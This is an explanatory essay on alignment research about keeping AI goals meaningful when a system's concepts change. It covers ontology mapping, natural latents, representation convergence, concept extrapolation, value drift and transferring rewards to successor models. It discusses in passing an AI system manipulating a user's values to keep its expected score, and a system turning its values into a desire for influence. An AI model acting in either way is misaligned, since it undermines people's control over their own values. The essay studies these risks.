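De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how states behave, not on their names. If the two models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names of their states, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to such a matching. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse. Ideally, if the agent translated a new state into the old model, predicted the result of an action there and translated that result back, it would get the same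 answer as by predicting directly in the new model.

De Blanc measures the gap between the two sets of predictions by D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, which is zero when they are identical. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The method then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

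The printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the two observation terms, which makes the multiplication impossible. The version here follows de Blanc's written explanation of the formula instead.

### A corridor with one more cell

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best φ that the program found was this, with each column showing which old cells a new cell corresponds to:

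| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old values (0, 0, 0, 1) become (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the goal is still the right end. De Blanc considers this the most natural answer, but allows that someone might argue for the fourth cell because the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

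In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and to the new middle cell with probability 0.270. It sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to the middle cell with probability 0.283. A round trip from the old model to the new one and back returns the four old cells to themselves with probabilities 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. For a round trip starting from the new model, the five cells' return probabilities are 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715 and 1.

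De Blanc describes both round trips as close to perfect. This overstates the result for the middle cell, which is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours (0.360 and 0.355) than as itself. Some loss is unavoidable because five cells have to be mapped to four and back.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third cell. The same φ gives the new cells the values (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent would go to the fourth cell. That is correct if its programmers wanted it next to the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. In the old corridor these were the same place, and the agent can't tell from the structure of the models which one the programmers meant.

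The method can also lose a value completely. Suppose the old model has two states that could be swapped without changing any prediction, but a silent patient is in pain in one and comfortable in the other. Swapping the two states in φ and φ⁻¹ leaves the minimised sum unchanged, so the method is as likely to reverse a preference for the patient's comfort as to preserve it.

The method also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions, and both models must be finite. The program improved φ by small steps from random starting points and often got stuck, so de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

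### Values refer to things people infer

De Blanc's agent at least has its old model written down, but nobody has such a model for people. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly value things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, meaning that people infer them from what they see and hear instead of observing them directly. People also care about the real state of these things, not just about believing that all is well.

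Wentworth imagines an AI system that has someone rank possible worlds based on pictures from them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The system may infer that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

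Having people rank the system's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because they can't predict everything an action would lead to, and the action may not fit their model of the world at all. People's own behaviour also doesn't reveal all of their values. For example, someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

A system meant to help a person may therefore make bad predictions if it uses that person's model of the world. If it uses a better model, the things the person values may not appear in it. For instance, someone may value the happiness of ghosts, but "ghost" probably doesn't refer to anything in the world. "Tree", however, refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise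 this pattern.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalises the point about trees. It holds that many kinds of minds learning about the same world will form roughly the same concepts. If so, most human concepts would have a counterpart in a more capable system's model. One reason to believe the hypothesis is that children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could refer to.

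Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify a kind of concept for which they can prove that a translation exists. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two separate regions of a gas. A latent variable Λ (lambda) is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so the remaining uncertainty H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) is zero, or at most a small error ε.

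An earlier essay, also titled *Natural Latents*, gives a simple example. Alice draws random purple and green lines. Bob receives a copy without the purple lines and adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent because anyone can read them off either picture, and someone who knows them learns nothing more about Bob's picture from Alice's.

Temperature is a natural latent in a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any reasonably large region gives nearly the same temperature, and someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one region from the detailed state of a distant one.

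Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if one latent mediates between the two parts, and another meets the redundancy condition, then the first determines the second. Everything the two parts have in common has to go through the mediating latent, and that includes anything readable from both. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left in the second latent is at most

ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy).

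For example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results usually match, unless the coin is very close to fair. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero, and the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

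In the second theorem, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between the two variables. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. It must be natural because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so hers has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

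In de Blanc's example, this means the agent could keep its goal even though its concept of "atom" doesn't carry over to the quantum model. If that model makes the same predictions about separate regions of the gas, and explains what those regions have in common, it must contain something that determines temperature.

The guarantee has gaps that matter for values. It assumes that both models make the same predictions about the two parts, but a more capable system would presumably predict many things better than people do. Still, the models only have to agree on the parts in question, and people already predict some things well. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if each part determines some shared quantity and the parts are otherwise independent. Someone may also want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy. The friend's happiness may have left traces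 in only one place, or none, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee that another model represents it, even if happiness in general is a natural concept.

A proof that a translation exists also doesn't provide a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people and machines would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. In *The Plan*, a 2025 update on this research, Wentworth proposes checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. In 2026, a sympathetic reader still found "big gaps" in the literature and complained in *A Test Suite for Concepts* that too few examples had been worked out in detail.

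### Do different models form the same concepts?

Comparisons of neural networks offer indirect evidence on whether different minds form the same concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if some learned from text and others from images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to people: if brains share the same representation, larger and more broadly trained models should match brain activity more closely.

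*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. The study compared 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Embeddings with many dimensions can look similar by chance when there are few examples. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which favors larger models because they have more layers to choose from.

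To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images and recalculated the best score hundreds of times. They then counted only similarity above a threshold c that unrelated data rarely exceed:

calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if this is negative.

If the observed similarity is 0.44 and the threshold is 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.20. The researchers then checked how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability.

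| What the measure compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities between all items (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall shape (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Each item's ten nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The representations of more capable models therefore match more closely in which items are most alike, but there is little evidence that they converge in overall shape. Gröger and colleagues also found no agreement between models in how far apart neighbouring items are.

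*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the convergence isn't only local. For each model, the researchers found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then measured how many links two models shared. This overlap also increased with capability after the same correction. But the set includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links are local. That may partly explain why the new measure correlates at 0.968 with the neighbour-based measure.

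You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight for how well the two models agreed on its length:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ (tau) makes the comparison stricter. With τ = 0.1, lengths that differ by 10% get a weight of 0.39, and about 35% of the original agreement between models remained. With τ = 0.01, the same difference gets a weight close to zero, and 5.5% remained. The tendency of capable models to agree more also weakened, which is more informative than the drop in agreement, since a stricter standard inevitably causes some drop.

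This partly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. It suggests that a goal may translate better if it depends on which things count as the same kind than if it depends on exactly how similar they are. But these networks learned from text and pictures that people had made or selected, so they may agree because they picked up human categories. An AI system that learned in a different way might not share those categories. The comparisons also used images and text from Wikipedia and didn't test values specifically.

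### When the features of a concept come apart

Stuart Armstrong takes a different approach and expects concepts to break. He uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features that a goal relies on stop occurring together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) is named for the task of safely extending a concept from the context where it was defined to a more general one.

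Some concepts have only one sensible extension, and others have several. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that a car in a new colour is obviously still a car, but the everyday idea of temperature has at least two extensions, the quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. His main historical example of a successful extension is "all men are created equal", which led to votes for women, though its writers didn't intend that.

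Armstrong's method first uses new data to find which features can vary separately. Suppose each training image shows either a zero above a zero, labeled "zero", or a one above a one, labeled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could rely on any of hundreds, such as the upper-left curve of the zero. New images of a zero above a one, even without labels, show that the top and bottom digits can differ. The program can then produce two candidate rules, one based on the top digit and one on the bottom, and ignore the other features.

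Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, turned this into a test with pictures of faces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every other face has "SAD". A program must learn two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. It also gets unlabelled pictures, some of which have a word that conflicts with the expression.

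The company's method scored 0.925 when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were in conflict, and it averaged 0.903 as that share ranged from 0% to 30%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a method can score 0.75 with almost no skill. Two copies of a perfect word classifier would do so by being right about every word and half of the expressions. The company compared its method with DivDis, an earlier method that works best when about half of the pictures conflict. It also designed the test itself and hadn't yet published its own method.

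A reader objected that the task looks like sorting unlabelled pictures into four groups, which is an ordinary machine-learning problem. The company replied that it meant the test as a simple version of something engineers could use to monitor a deployed system.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to an agent playing a video game, also called CoinRun, in which it gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" were the same goal. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards, and the researchers' algorithm produced both goals as candidates.

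| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that a person chose | 71.70% |

The person only had to look at two pictures, one typical of each goal, and pick the right one. Armstrong and colleagues report a more than four-fold improvement, but this compares how far each agent outscored a random one (16.20 points against 3.63). The agent that got the person's answer also trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, and the standard agent apparently didn't, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

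### Choosing between the candidates

In the first section's example, Iris valued clear explanations of a system's reasoning, and every clear explanation she had judged was also faithful to that reasoning. When clarity and faithfulness no longer go together, a cautious system could look for explanations that score well on both. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidate values, so that a very high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other. Suppose three explanations score (9, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 9) on clarity and faithfulness. Each totals 10, but the sums of the natural logarithms are 2.2, 3.2 and 2.2, so the system would pick the second.

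Conservative combination doesn't work if the candidates are exact opposites. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong on AXRP, gave the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. One candidate is that they will always want a high balance, and another is that they will want a low one after a certain date. After that date, no balance is good under both candidates. Armstrong said that a system should ignore such reversals unless there is evidence for them, and that conservative combination is "more a placeholder than a full method".

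The other option is to show Iris a clear but false explanation and a faithful one that is hard to follow, and ask which she prefers. One answer may settle the matter, but only if the right meaning is among the candidates and she can tell the explanations apart. People could easily tell a coin from a wall, but they might not notice the genocide in Wentworth's example unless the system had already identified it as worth pointing out.

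The three approaches need different information about the old and new concepts:

| | Old concept | New concepts | Choice of translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Blanc's map | A complete model with a value for every state | A complete model with the same sensors and actions | The closest match in behaviour |
| Natural latents | Readable from either of two parts of the world, and explains what they share | The same predictions about both parts, and some explanation of what they share | Proof that one exists, but no procedure for finding it |
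| Concept extrapolation | Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples in which the features come apart | A cautious mixture, or a person's answer |

Concept extrapolation is the easiest method to use with human values, because it needs only examples and answers to a few questions. It is also the only one that allows for an old concept to have two reasonable successors. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a comfortable temperature might learn that damp air feels warmer than dry air at the same thermometer reading. It could use the theorem about natural latents to conclude that physical temperature still exists in its new model, but it would still have to ask whether the people in the room cared about the reading or about feeling warm.

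## Which values survive a change of worldview, and should they?

Even when a value translates perfectly into new concepts, a person may stop caring about it because they understand the concept behind it better. The AI researcher Richard Ngo worries that this could happen to many human values. It does happen to some people who lose a religious faith. Which values they lose seems to depend on why they held them, and their earlier choices may not reveal those reasons.

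### Concepts that may stop making sense

Ngo's simplest example is a dislike of betting. Someone who learns to reason carefully about uncertainty can see every action as a kind of bet, since even going to work carries some risk. "Betting" is then no longer a basic category, and it becomes hard to keep objecting to it. Theorems about rational choice show that people with inconsistent preferences will make payments that predictably lose them money. But Ngo sees no principled line between losing money and spending it on something one values, such as not having to bet, so the theorems don't settle whether the person should give up the dislike.

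Ngo has similar doubts about happiness. Suppose it comes from reward prediction error, the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected. If their expectations are accurate, these errors average zero, so lasting happiness would require them to keep being wrong about the future. He suggests that the concept of happiness may not make much sense given a complete understanding of minds, and compares this with the Buddhist view of happiness as an illusion.

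Other values could fail in the same way. If engineers could copy minds, "my survival" might mean the survival of the original, of any copy or of all of them. If they could design minds, they could satisfy any number of preferences by creating beings that want only what they already have.

The general argument has three premises:

1. Human values grew out of learned rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolution shaped as proxies for reproduction.
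2. Rules of thumb rely on limited, messy concepts, which tend not to hold up when someone understands the world better.
3. People find it hard to go on caring about a concept that no longer makes sense to them.

The second premise is the most doubtful, because a concept can be clear without being fundamental. One reader objected that betting still differs from buying groceries in how much is at risk. The same reader reports feeling happy listening to favourite singers without being at all surprised by how well they sing. If that is right, the prediction-error theory is wrong about happiness and doesn't undermine happiness as a value.

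Ngo also expects some values to last. In *Value systematization*, he argues that even a superintelligent system would model the world with concepts at many scales, as people do, and not just as a list of particles. Intelligence and power would probably still be simple concepts in such a model, and he thinks human flourishing might be nearly as simple. But a simple value isn't necessarily safe, because a system that cared only about power could keep that value through many changes of worldview.

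### When a believer loses her faith

Suppose Anna prays every morning and gives a tenth of her income to her church, which runs a soup kitchen. Then she stops believing in God. One of Ngo's critics argues that her real values would survive:

1. If Anna valued something for its own sake, learning that it doesn't exist changes her beliefs but not her values. A child who finds out that his mother never baked the promised cake still wants cake.
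2. If she valued something only for what came with it, such as a sense of purpose, she can now pursue that directly.
3. Everything she valued belongs to one of these two groups.

On this view, people who stopped believing in immortal souls kept valuing persons and only revised their idea of what a person is. The critic suggests that we could even define values as whatever survives such changes.

That definition makes the claim impossible to refute and doesn't help predict what Anna will do. Her donations fit both compassion for hungry people and obedience to God. If she gives out of compassion, she'll probably continue, perhaps with another charity, but if she gives out of obedience, she may stop. Under the definition, we would find out which was her real value only after she had lost her faith.

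The comparison with cake is also weak. A missing cake doesn't affect the value of anything else, but many believers think that God is what makes other things good. If Anna thought so, she may be left with a value that no available action can serve. The critic accepts this result for a robot that cares only about pleasure and discovers that nothing in its universe has experiences. In the critic's view, the universe is then worthless to the robot, but the robot's values haven't changed. But if every option is now worth zero, the robot's values no longer rank the options as they used to, so they aren't invariant, and the robot can't use them to choose.

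Another reader argues that losing faith replaces one agent with another. A committed believer like Anna understands the world and goodness in terms of God, so she can't give up God and keep the rest. She can't imagine herself without faith and wouldn't accept that an unbelieving Anna carried on her commitments. If those commitments make her the agent she is, that agent no longer exists once she loses her faith, and a new one has her name. In the same way, later people with a different concept of a person replaced medieval people, who didn't revise their own.

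Anna's refusal to accept an heir may only be a belief that her religion encourages, and after losing her faith she may deny that anything essential changed. Deep changes often happen gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Neither the first coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows transforms anyone, but decades later the relationship has changed what both people want. If Anna's doubts grew over ten years, there was no day on which an AI system should have started treating her as somebody else. Even if the replacement view is correct, it supports Ngo's worry, because the believer's values are still gone.

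A third argument is that people have preferences about how others model them. An observer cannot read values directly off a brain and must first choose a model, for instance by deciding which atoms belong to the person and what to do when she says different things on different days. If people want to be understood in terms that include happiness, a system that drops happiness because its theory of minds has no such term is acting against their wishes rather than correcting a mistake.

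This argument works well for happiness, which helps explain what people do whatever neuroscientists discover about its causes. It's harder to apply to Anna. While she believes, she may want others to see her as a soul with duties to God. If her preference decides the matter, a system that has concluded there are no souls must still take her soul into account when it plans. If only concepts that help predict behaviour qualify, someone other than Anna decides which of her concepts count. She will also want others to see her differently after she loses her faith, and the argument gives no way to choose between her earlier and later wishes.

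### Reorganising values around simpler ones

Values can also change because someone tries to make them fit together. Ngo defines value systematisation as learning to represent one's earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that total welfare is what matters. A person might value honesty for its own sake at first, become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful.

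Scientists trade simplicity against fit with the data. In Ngo's account, someone who systematises their values trades simplicity against "conservatism", meaning how far they keep their existing values and goals. He gives no formula, but one way to write the trade-off is

cost = length of the new values + c × number of earlier judgements they reverse,

where c measures how conservative the person is. In this invented example, someone tries to summarise a hundred of their past moral judgements.

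| Values | Length | Judgements reversed | Cost, c = 1 | Cost, c = 5 | Cost, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate rules | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Welfare only | 10 | 6 | 16 | 40 | 130 |
| Welfare, plus keeping promises | 18 | 2 | 20 | 28 | 58 |

The least conservative person adopts welfare as their only value, the next adds an exception for promises, and the most conservative keeps all four rules. With c = 0, the best choice would be to have no values, because that has the shortest description.

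Systematisation therefore makes one person's values more compact, with fewer features and a shorter description. But the description is short only for a reader with the right concepts. "Do what God wants" is a simple value for Anna while she believes in God, but once she stops believing, she would have to spell out what God would have wanted. Ngo also notes that simpler values may need more complicated strategies. A person with a rule against lying can just not lie, while a utilitarian has to predict the effects of each lie.

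Systematisation also doesn't reduce the number of dimensions along which people differ, because they may simplify in different directions. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people with nearly identical moral rules, including one against coercion, who come to see the mind as a group of competing parts. They then have to decide whether it's coercion when one part controls the others through guilt. One decides that only coercing other people is wrong, while the other also tries to stop forcing themselves to do things. Both have the same improved model of the mind, and it doesn't show which of them is right.

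Whether simplifying loses content depends on which judgements change. The six judgements that "welfare only" reverses are a loss to anyone who still endorses them. But systematising can also answer questions that the old rules left open. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop it. Yet they see no moral difference between acting with a lever and acting with their hands. A simpler principle would settle this conflict, though its answer might be one they never held.

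A system can also lose nearly everything of value by pursuing a simple principle hard enough. *When does competition lead to recognisable values* describes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea that an AI system would do science and make art if it wanted to improve the compression of its sensory data. Yudkowsky replied that the system would do best by creating devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key. The encrypted strings look random until the key is revealed, then compress to almost nothing. This greatly improves compression without any science or art.

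Ngo thinks AI systems could lose good values in this way. For example, a system that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might reorganise both into a desire for influence over people. He also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. A system that wants resources might come to want only money if money is the only resource in its later training. He calls this account speculative, and expects that AI systems may systematise their values much less than people do.

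### Does a new belief require a new value?

A critic of systematisation sees no reason to give up the original values. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob may find it useful to improve the economy they live in, and may even use the state of the economy as a quick measure of how they are doing, but would still want a better economy only for the sake of Alice and Bob. If a simple principle W explains why someone values X, Y and Z, they still value X, Y and Z, and discovering W gives them no reason to value W instead. The critic thinks people sometimes switch because they forget that the larger goal was only a means.

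Ngo answers that learning a broader concept often changes the narrower ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that animals suit their environments, and the theory of evolution changed what they meant by it. The critic replies that such cases involve a mistaken or incomplete model, which is a separate problem. Someone who has a correct model of a gear and wants it to turn once a minute will still want that after learning what the whole machine does.

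Ngo and his critic partly agree by the end of their exchange. Ngo accepts that people have no reason to change a value if they have described its object correctly and it doesn't conflict with their other values. But he thinks that real agents rarely meet those conditions, and that they also want their preferences to be simple and to give clear answers. The critic doubts that the wish for simplicity is strong enough to override the values it would simplify.

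The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to share that doubt. He finds two common motives for making one's values systematic unsatisfying. One is a basic preference for consistency, and the other is the wish to avoid a series of trades that leaves a person where they started but with less money. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* similarly argues that powerful real-world systems will differ in type from the perfectly consistent agents of decision theory. Greater intelligence may therefore make systematising easier without making it necessary.

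### Should an AI system let values change?

Nearly everyone thinks some past changes in moral opinion, such as the rejection of slavery, were improvements. Yet many of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues read seemed to treat values as static.

A change in values isn't always an improvement, and later satisfaction is a poor test of whether it was. Many contented people would refuse a pill that would make them abandon their career, goals and family but leave them happier for life, and they don't seem to be making a mistake. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard distinguishes acquiring a new value from serving an old one better. Someone who learns to enjoy exercise in order to be healthy is still serving health, whereas someone who comes to value music for its own sake has gained a value that their earlier ones may not have recommended.

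An AI system could keep following people's present values, follow what they would want if they were better informed, or follow their values as they change. Suppose Anna has asked such a system to handle her donations to the church.

| | While Anna believes | After she loses her faith |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Keeps paying | Keeps paying |
| Extrapolate | Stops, if it predicts that a better-informed Anna would not believe | Same as before |
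| Track | Keeps paying | Stops, if she no longer wants to give |

**Fixing** protects values from manipulation and drift, but it also preserves mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that very stable institutions could threaten humanity's future if they carried out poorly chosen, inflexible values. It also says that such institutions could protect humane values, and its claims are mostly about what is feasible, not what is likely. A defender of fixing can reply that later generations wouldn't be free even if we left their values open, because, as C. S. Lewis observed, each generation's growing power over nature also gives it more power over later generations, including over what they value. The defender could also fix the reasons behind choices instead of the choices themselves. If the system had recorded that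 Anna gave in order to feed hungry people, it could ask her about another charity.

**Coherent extrapolated volition**, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would have a very capable AI system work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were. The system would then act where those wishes agree. This requires people's extrapolated wishes to overlap, and they may not. It does not require an objective morality, though some critics think it does.

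A more serious objection is that there may be no single correct extrapolation. The two people who disagreed about coercing themselves started with almost the same values and received the same new information. Other people might reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order. One reply is to extrapolate in many ways and use only the results that most of the extrapolations share. A supporter of the proposal imagines testing this with many simulated civilisations, but acknowledges that the simulated people might suffer. The extrapolations could also share few results. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, published in 2025, examines whether most people will come to aim at what is good. William MacAskill, who co-wrote it, now estimates the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5–10% of what it could be.

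**Tracking** leaves people in charge of how their values change, but it gives the system an incentive to interfere with those changes. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes this conflict between learning future values and following current ones. Suppose a system expects to score 10 points by its current values if they stay as they are. If Anna changes her mind and it adopts her new values, it expects to score only 6. It would then give up anything less than 4 points to keep her from changing her mind. If the new values were easier to satisfy, it would have a reason to push her towards them.

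Armstrong proposes an "indifferent" agent, which has no such motive. The usual method adds compensation to the agent's score, here 4 points if the values change, so that it expects 10 either way. This removes the reason for deliberate manipulation, but a system that talks to Anna every day may still influence her by accident. The compensation also leaves it with no reason to protect her from anyone else who wants to change her values.

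For a system that serves one person, tracking still seems the best of the three, because Anna can correct it both before and after she loses her faith. It's much less suitable for irreversible decisions, because her later self couldn't undo them. For those, a cautious system could act only when her present values and several plausible extrapolations of them all support the action, and otherwise keep her options open.

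## Does a value representation carry over to a stronger or successor model?

People's judgements and written descriptions of good behaviour are the easiest to carry over to a new model, because any language model can learn from text. But two models can learn different things from the same text. Directions and weights from one network usually mean little in another, unless the two networks started out the same.

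### Four things to carry over

If a company replaces the chatbot that Iris, Omar and Lena use, it could keep their recorded judgements, a written specification of how the chatbot should behave, the reward model, or directions and weights from the old network.

| | What developers must refit | Where an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | The reward function, on the new model's embeddings | The new model may explain the same judgements differently |
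| Written specification | Nothing in the text, but they must train the new model to follow it | The new model may interpret the words differently |
| Reward model | Nothing, if they keep its old network | The new model may produce answers that the reward model misjudges |
| Internal directions or weights | A map between the old embeddings and the new ones | The map may match the wrong features |

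Recorded judgements don't change when the model does, but they may fit several reward functions. Iris's record fits a weight on clarity and a weight on faithfulness equally well, so the old network might have learned the first and the new one the second, both consistent with the data. A specification for "transparent" answers has the same ambiguity, because the word can mean either clear or faithful.

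A company can keep using its old reward model with a stronger chatbot because the reward model scores text, regardless of which model wrote it. The risk is that the stronger chatbot will produce answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, and that the reward model will misjudge them. A new reward model built on the stronger network might judge those answers better, but someone has to label its training data.

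### Learning from a weaker teacher

The old model could label the training data for its successor. Researchers hope for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger student learns from a weaker teacher's labels and ends up better than the teacher. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a student still does well on preferences from a different source.

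They first trained a small reward model on correct preference labels from half of a dataset. This teacher then labelled the other half with probabilities, and a larger model learned only from those. If the teacher gives the first answer a probability q of being better and the student gives it p, the student's loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The loss is smallest when p = q, so a student that fitted the teacher's labels perfectly would also copy the teacher's mistakes. The hope is that a stronger model will learn the general pattern more easily than the mistakes.

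The table shows the share of preferences each model predicted correctly after training on the HelpSteer3 dataset. The teacher was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the larger model had 8 billion.

| | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Strong student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Strong student, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
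| Strong model, correct labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on all three datasets, but on Anthropic Helpful it did only slightly better than chance. Trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels, the strong model reached 72.6% there, 18.2 points above the student. Replacing the teacher's HelpSteer3 labels with correct ones would have closed only 6.6 points of that gap. The other 11.7 points come from the move to a new dataset. Averaged over all 24 tests on new datasets, the gap was 6.4 points, of which 5.2 points remained with correct labels.

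It is hard to tell how much of this comes from a difference in values. All three datasets are about helpfulness, but the preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The rating procedures also differ, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 instead of people.

Anchoring is Le and colleagues' remedy. They keep a frozen copy of the strong model from before this training and penalise the student for moving away from it:

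loss = loss on the teacher's labels + λ × average squared distance between the two models' activations.

They suspect that the original network already has features useful for judging many kinds of answers, and that training on one dataset distorts them. Anchoring raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by only about one point on average, and the improvement from 54.4% to 61.2% in the table was the largest of the 24. In another test, with Qwen models, the anchored student scored 56.8%, below its teacher's 59.4%. A large λ generally made results worse because the student could no longer learn enough from the labels.

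Anchoring also works only within one network. If the successor has different embeddings, its activations are in different coordinates from the old model's, so the distance between them isn't meaningful.

### Borrowing a reward from a smaller model

Developers could also avoid training the larger model at all. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, show how to do this for models that generate images. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, the best result of training on a reward r gives each image z a probability proportional to p(z) exp(r(z)/β), where p(z) is the original probability. Rearranging this gives

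r(z)/β = log(p_tuned(z) / p_untuned(z)) + a constant.

A small model's tuned and untuned versions therefore contain the reward between them, even if nobody kept the reward function. Researchers call this an implicit reward. Xie and colleagues apply it to a larger model by making each image's new probability proportional to

p_large(z) × (p_tuned(z) / p_untuned(z))ʷ.

Suppose there are only two possible images. The untuned small model gives each a 50% probability, the tuned one gives the first 80%, and the large model gives the first 30%. With w = 1, the large model's probability for the first image rises to 63%, and with w = 2 it rises to 87%. Real image models start from noise and remove it in steps, so at each step the method adds w times the difference between the small models' outputs to the large model's output.

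In one experiment, two versions of a model with 2.5 billion parameters guided a model with 8 billion. Training had rewarded the small model for following prompts about details such as the number and position of objects. The large model's score on this task rose from 0.68 to 0.90, close to the tuned small model's 0.93. When Xie and colleagues increased w further, most of the scores they tracked peaked and then fell, much as chatbots get worse when developers optimise them too hard against a reward model.

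This is limited evidence about values. Counting objects correctly is a skill with a checkable result. Other experiments came closer to values by using rewards that predict which images people prefer, but automatic scorers judged the results. The models must also represent images in the same format, so the method works only within a model family. The small pair's probabilities are informative only about images that the small model might plausibly produce. A stronger model may generate images outside that range, where the borrowed reward is least reliable.

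Other researchers have adjusted large language models' word probabilities in a similar way, using a small pair of tuned and untuned models.

### Text about how AI systems behave

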